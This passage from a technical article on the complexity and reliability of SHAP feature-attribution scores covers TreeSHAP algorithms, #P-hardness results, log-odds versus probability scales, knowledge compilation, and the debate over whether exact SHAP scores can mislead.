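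Users had discussed the discrepancy on GitHub before Van den Broeck and colleagues published their example, and one of the algorithm's authors took part. The names are still confusing. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* calls the path-dependent algorithm "Conditional TreeSHAP", although it does not compute conditional scores.

Computing conditional SHAP scores on a data set is #P-hard even for a tree with a single test, so no polynomial-time repair is possible, assuming #P-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that the problem remains hard when the original data is replaced by the distribution that the tree's own counts describe. Any data set can be turned into a tree that tests every feature in a fixed order and ends in a leaf for each distinct row. Including dead ends, this tree is at most twice the size of the data set, and its counts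 reproduce the data exactly.

The interventional algorithm avoids the problem by computing a different quantity, for which polynomial-time algorithms exist. It also avoids the hardness of tree ensembles that vote. For a scikit-learn random forest classifier, TreeExplainer explains the class probabilities, averaged over the trees. Marzouk and colleagues call this soft voting, as opposed to hard voting, where the explained output is the winning class. A user who wants to know why the forest chose one class over another has to either accept an explanation of the probabilities or use a slower explainer.

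Developers are still making the exact tree algorithms faster. For a single tree, shapiq uses a C++ implementation of Linear TreeSHAP, an algorithm from 2022. It evaluates a polynomial at a number of points equal to the tree's depth and recovers the scores by interpolation, much like the reduction from scores to average outputs. For large interventional calculations, shapiq can use an optional package called Woodelf, and shapiq's source code includes a warning for users who would save time by installing it. The shap library can run TreeSHAP on graphics processors, and a release candidate for SHAP 0.53.0 extends this to LightGBM models with categorical features.

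### Log-odds and probabilities

The SHAP scores of a logistic regression are easy to compute for the log-odds, which are a weighted sum of the features, but #P-hard to compute for the probability, which is $\sigma$ applied to that sum. When there are two classes, XGBoost, a popular program for building tree ensembles, similarly adds up its trees' outputs to get the log-odds and applies $\sigma$ to get the probability. By default, TreeExplainer explains the log-odds of these classifiers.

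The choice of scale can change which feature comes first. Consider a bank whose log-odds of approval are $-12+10X_1+3X_2$. Three quarters of applicants have a regular income ($X_1=1$), one quarter have a guarantor ($X_2=1$), and the two features are independent. An applicant with both has log-odds of 1, or a probability of 0.73. There are at least three ways to score the features:

| Value of a set of known features | Income | Guarantor | Sum |
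|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-odds | 2.50 | 2.25 | 4.75 |
| Average probability | 0.125 | 0.402 | 0.527 |
| Average probability, converted to log-odds | 0.59 | 1.77 | 2.36 |

Income ranks first on the log-odds scale, but on the probability scale the guarantor's score is three times as large as income's. Income has a huge weight, but most applicants have an income, so learning whether an applicant has one seldom changes the probability much. A large weight can make up for this in an average of log-odds, which have no limits, but not in an average of probabilities, which cannot fall below 0 however low the log-odds are.

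A user who switches to log-odds can also no longer read a score as a change in probability. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.88, but a probability of 0.99 only to 0.9986. The user can convert the sum of the scores and the average log-odds back into the predicted probability, as the TreeExplainer documentation explains, but cannot convert the scores individually. An auditor therefore cannot use log-odds scores to determine whether the postcode added more than 0.05 to the probability of approval.

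The last row of the table corresponds to the `logit` option of KernelExplainer, which averages probabilities and then converts the averages to log-odds. The conversion does not make the exact scores easy to compute, because the difficulty comes from averaging the probabilities. By the efficiency identity, the scores sum to the log-odds of the prediction minus the log-odds of the average probability. Anyone who knows the scores to enough digits can therefore recover the average probability of a logistic regression, which is #P-hard to compute. ExactExplainer has a similar option, but by default it replaces the conversion with a linear approximation so that a logistic regression stays additive.

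TreeExplainer can also produce scores in probability units, but only with background data. According to its documentation, these scores add up to the probability. If each tree tests only one feature, the ensemble is a logistic regression, and computing exact baseline scores for its probability is #P-hard. Assuming, as is usual, that #P-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, TreeExplainer's scores cannot be the exact Shapley values for every ensemble if its algorithm runs in polynomial time. ExactExplainer can compute the probability scores by brute force for models with up to about 15 features, and PermutationExplainer can estimate them for larger models.

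### What worst-case results leave open

Hardness theorems describe how running time grows with instance size. They imply nothing about any particular number of features. Brute force is often fast enough for a model with 12 features, and many models in medicine and lending are small enough for it or can be made so without losing much accuracy.

In the phrase "#P-hard under the uniform distribution", the distribution is over features, not models, so the theorem does not imply that exact SHAP scores are hard to compute for a typical logistic regression. The hard instances in the proofs are models built to encode another problem, such as number partitioning, and a model that learned its weights from data may have nothing in common with them. Nobody has shown that trained models are generally easy either, so one usually has to try computing exact scores for a particular model to find out whether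 it is feasible.

One way to try to compute exact SHAP scores is knowledge compilation, which translates a model into a deterministic and decomposable circuit. Arenas and colleagues cite Bertossi and León's use of it for binarized neural networks.

A network with 30 yes/no inputs and one hidden layer of three neurons shows why this can work. A decision diagram can read the inputs one at a time and count, for each neuron, how many of them agree with its weights. Before it reads input $j$, each count lies between 0 and $j-1$, so there are at most $j^3$ different states. Adding these up for all 30 inputs gives 216,225 nodes at most. Each node tests one input and becomes a few gates of a circuit:

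$$(X_j \text{ AND } A)\ \text{ OR }\ (\text{NOT } X_j \text{ AND } B),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the circuits for the two branches. The OR gate is deterministic because $X_j$ cannot be both 1 and 0, and the AND gates are decomposable because $A$ and $B$ only read later inputs.

The circuit has about 1.5 million wires. With independent features, computing all 30 scores takes roughly 40 billion arithmetic operations, which a laptop can do in minutes. Brute force would take about $2\times10^{14}$ runs of the network. The translation has to be done only once, because the same circuit works for every input and every distribution with independent features.

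Wide networks have too many states for this simple construction. A compiler may still find a small circuit for a particular wide network, since many states may never occur or may lead to the same output.

### Whether exact scores can mislead

Huang and Marques-Silva found classifiers for which the exact SHAP scores rank a feature that has no influence on the prediction above one that determines it. If they are right, computing exact scores faster will not solve this problem. Most other criticism of SHAP scores concerns estimates, or the choice between conditional and interventional scores.

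Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give a small example with a regression tree. It has two fair, independent features and returns these values:

| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is $(1,1)$. When $X_1=1$, the output is 1 whatever the value of $X_2$, so changing the prediction requires changing $X_1$. But $X_1$ scores 0 and $X_2$ scores 1/4. $X_1$ scores 0 because learning it raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1 when nothing is known but lowers it from 5/4 to 1 when $X_2$ is known, and these two contributions cancel.

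Létoffé and colleagues call a set of features an abductive explanation if fixing those features guarantees the prediction and no proper subset does. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. In the example, the only abductive explanation is $\{X_1\}$, so $X_2$ is irrelevant. Létoffé and colleagues call scores misleading if a relevant feature has a score of 0 or an irrelevant feature has a nonzero score.

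They keep Shapley's formula and blame the value function. Two of their replacements are:

- The similarity value function, which gives the probability that the output stays the same, or close enough, when the features in $S$ are known.
- The guarantee value function, which is 1 if the features in $S$ are enough to guarantee such an output and 0 otherwise.

For the regression tree, $X_1$ scores 1/2 with the similarity function and 1 with the guarantee function, and $X_2$ scores 0 with both. For the approved applicant $(1,1,1)$ in the lending rule, the guarantee function gives income a score of 2/3 and the guarantor and the collateral 1/6 each. These equal the baseline scores with the reference input $(0,0,0)$, because 0 is the worst value an unknown feature can take in this rule.

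Only the guarantee function rules out misleading scores in all cases. For a yes/no classifier, the similarity function gives the ordinary scores, with the sign changed when the prediction is 0, so its scores can mislead in the same way. For example, the earlier classifier returns 1 only on $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, so it predicts 0 on the input $(1,1,1)$. $X_1$ is relevant to this prediction because fixing $X_1$ and $X_3$ guarantees it, while fixing either one alone does not. The ordinary and similarity scores of $X_1$ are both 0, but the guarantee function gives it a score of 1/6.

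### The cost of the redefined scores

Like the ordinary scores, the similarity scores can be computed in polynomial time for deterministic and decomposable circuits. Computing the similarity scores is #P-hard for formulas that are ANDs of ORs or ORs of ANDs. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the guarantee scores is NP-hard even for deterministic and decomposable circuits, and the only polynomial-time case they give is a model written out as a full table.

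Guarantee scores are #P-hard to compute for decision trees, even though ordinary scores are easy to compute for them when features are independent. The proof is a reduction from the #P-hard problem of counting a graph's vertex covers, which are the sets of nodes that touch every edge. The decision tree has a feature for each node of the graph and a selector feature for each edge. It tests the selectors one after another. At the first selector that equals 0, it tests the features of that edge's two nodes and returns 0 if both are 0, and 1 otherwise. If all the selectors are 1, it returns 1.

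For the all-ones input, a set of known features guarantees the output exactly when, for each edge, it contains the selector or at least one of the two nodes. The guaranteeing sets without selectors are the vertex covers. To separate them from the others, the reduction replaces each selector with $k$ selectors that must all be 0 before the tree tests the edge. It also adds features at the top of the tree that must all be 1 for the output to be 1, so every guaranteeing set contains them. As in the earlier reductions, the scores of one of these added features for different values of $k$ and different numbers of added features give linear equations that can be solved for the number of vertex covers.

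Létoffé and colleagues also modified the shap library to estimate the similarity scores by explaining whether the output stays the same. The modified version takes about as long to run as the original. They tested both on all 112 possible inputs to six small decision trees with more than two classes. The original library ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 inputs, and the modified version did so for none. However, the trees come from the earlier paper by Huang and Marques-Silva, who chose them to illustrate the problem, so the test does not show how often it occurs in models that people use.

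### Replies to the objection

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) defends Shapley values against an earlier critique by Kumar and colleagues, who saw the existence of two rival versions as a fundamental problem. It argues that each version is meaningful in its own setting, interventional scores for understanding a model and conditional scores for understanding correlations in the data. This does not answer Létoffé and colleagues, because the features in their example are independent and both versions therefore give the same scores.

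A better defence is that SHAP scores are meant to divide up the difference between the prediction and the average output, not to measure relevance. In the regression tree, that difference is 1/4. Learning only that $X_2=1$ raises the expected output by 1/2, so it makes sense for $X_2$ to get credit for an above-average prediction. On this view, the scores are correct, and the mistake is to read a score of 0 as "this feature does not matter". But many people do read it that way, and software encourages this by ranking features by the size of their scores.

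The redefined scores have their own weakness when the output is a number, because someone must choose a tolerance, meaning how close two outputs must be to count as the same. In the regression tree, $X_2$ is irrelevant if the tolerance is just below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, the value that Létoffé and colleagues state, their definition treats 1 and 3/2 as similar. Fixing either feature then guarantees the prediction, so both features are relevant and the guarantee scores change from 1 and 0 to 1/2 each. The example therefore needs a slightly smaller tolerance than the published one. Ordinary SHAP scores need no tolerance, and a small change in the model's outputs changes them only a little.
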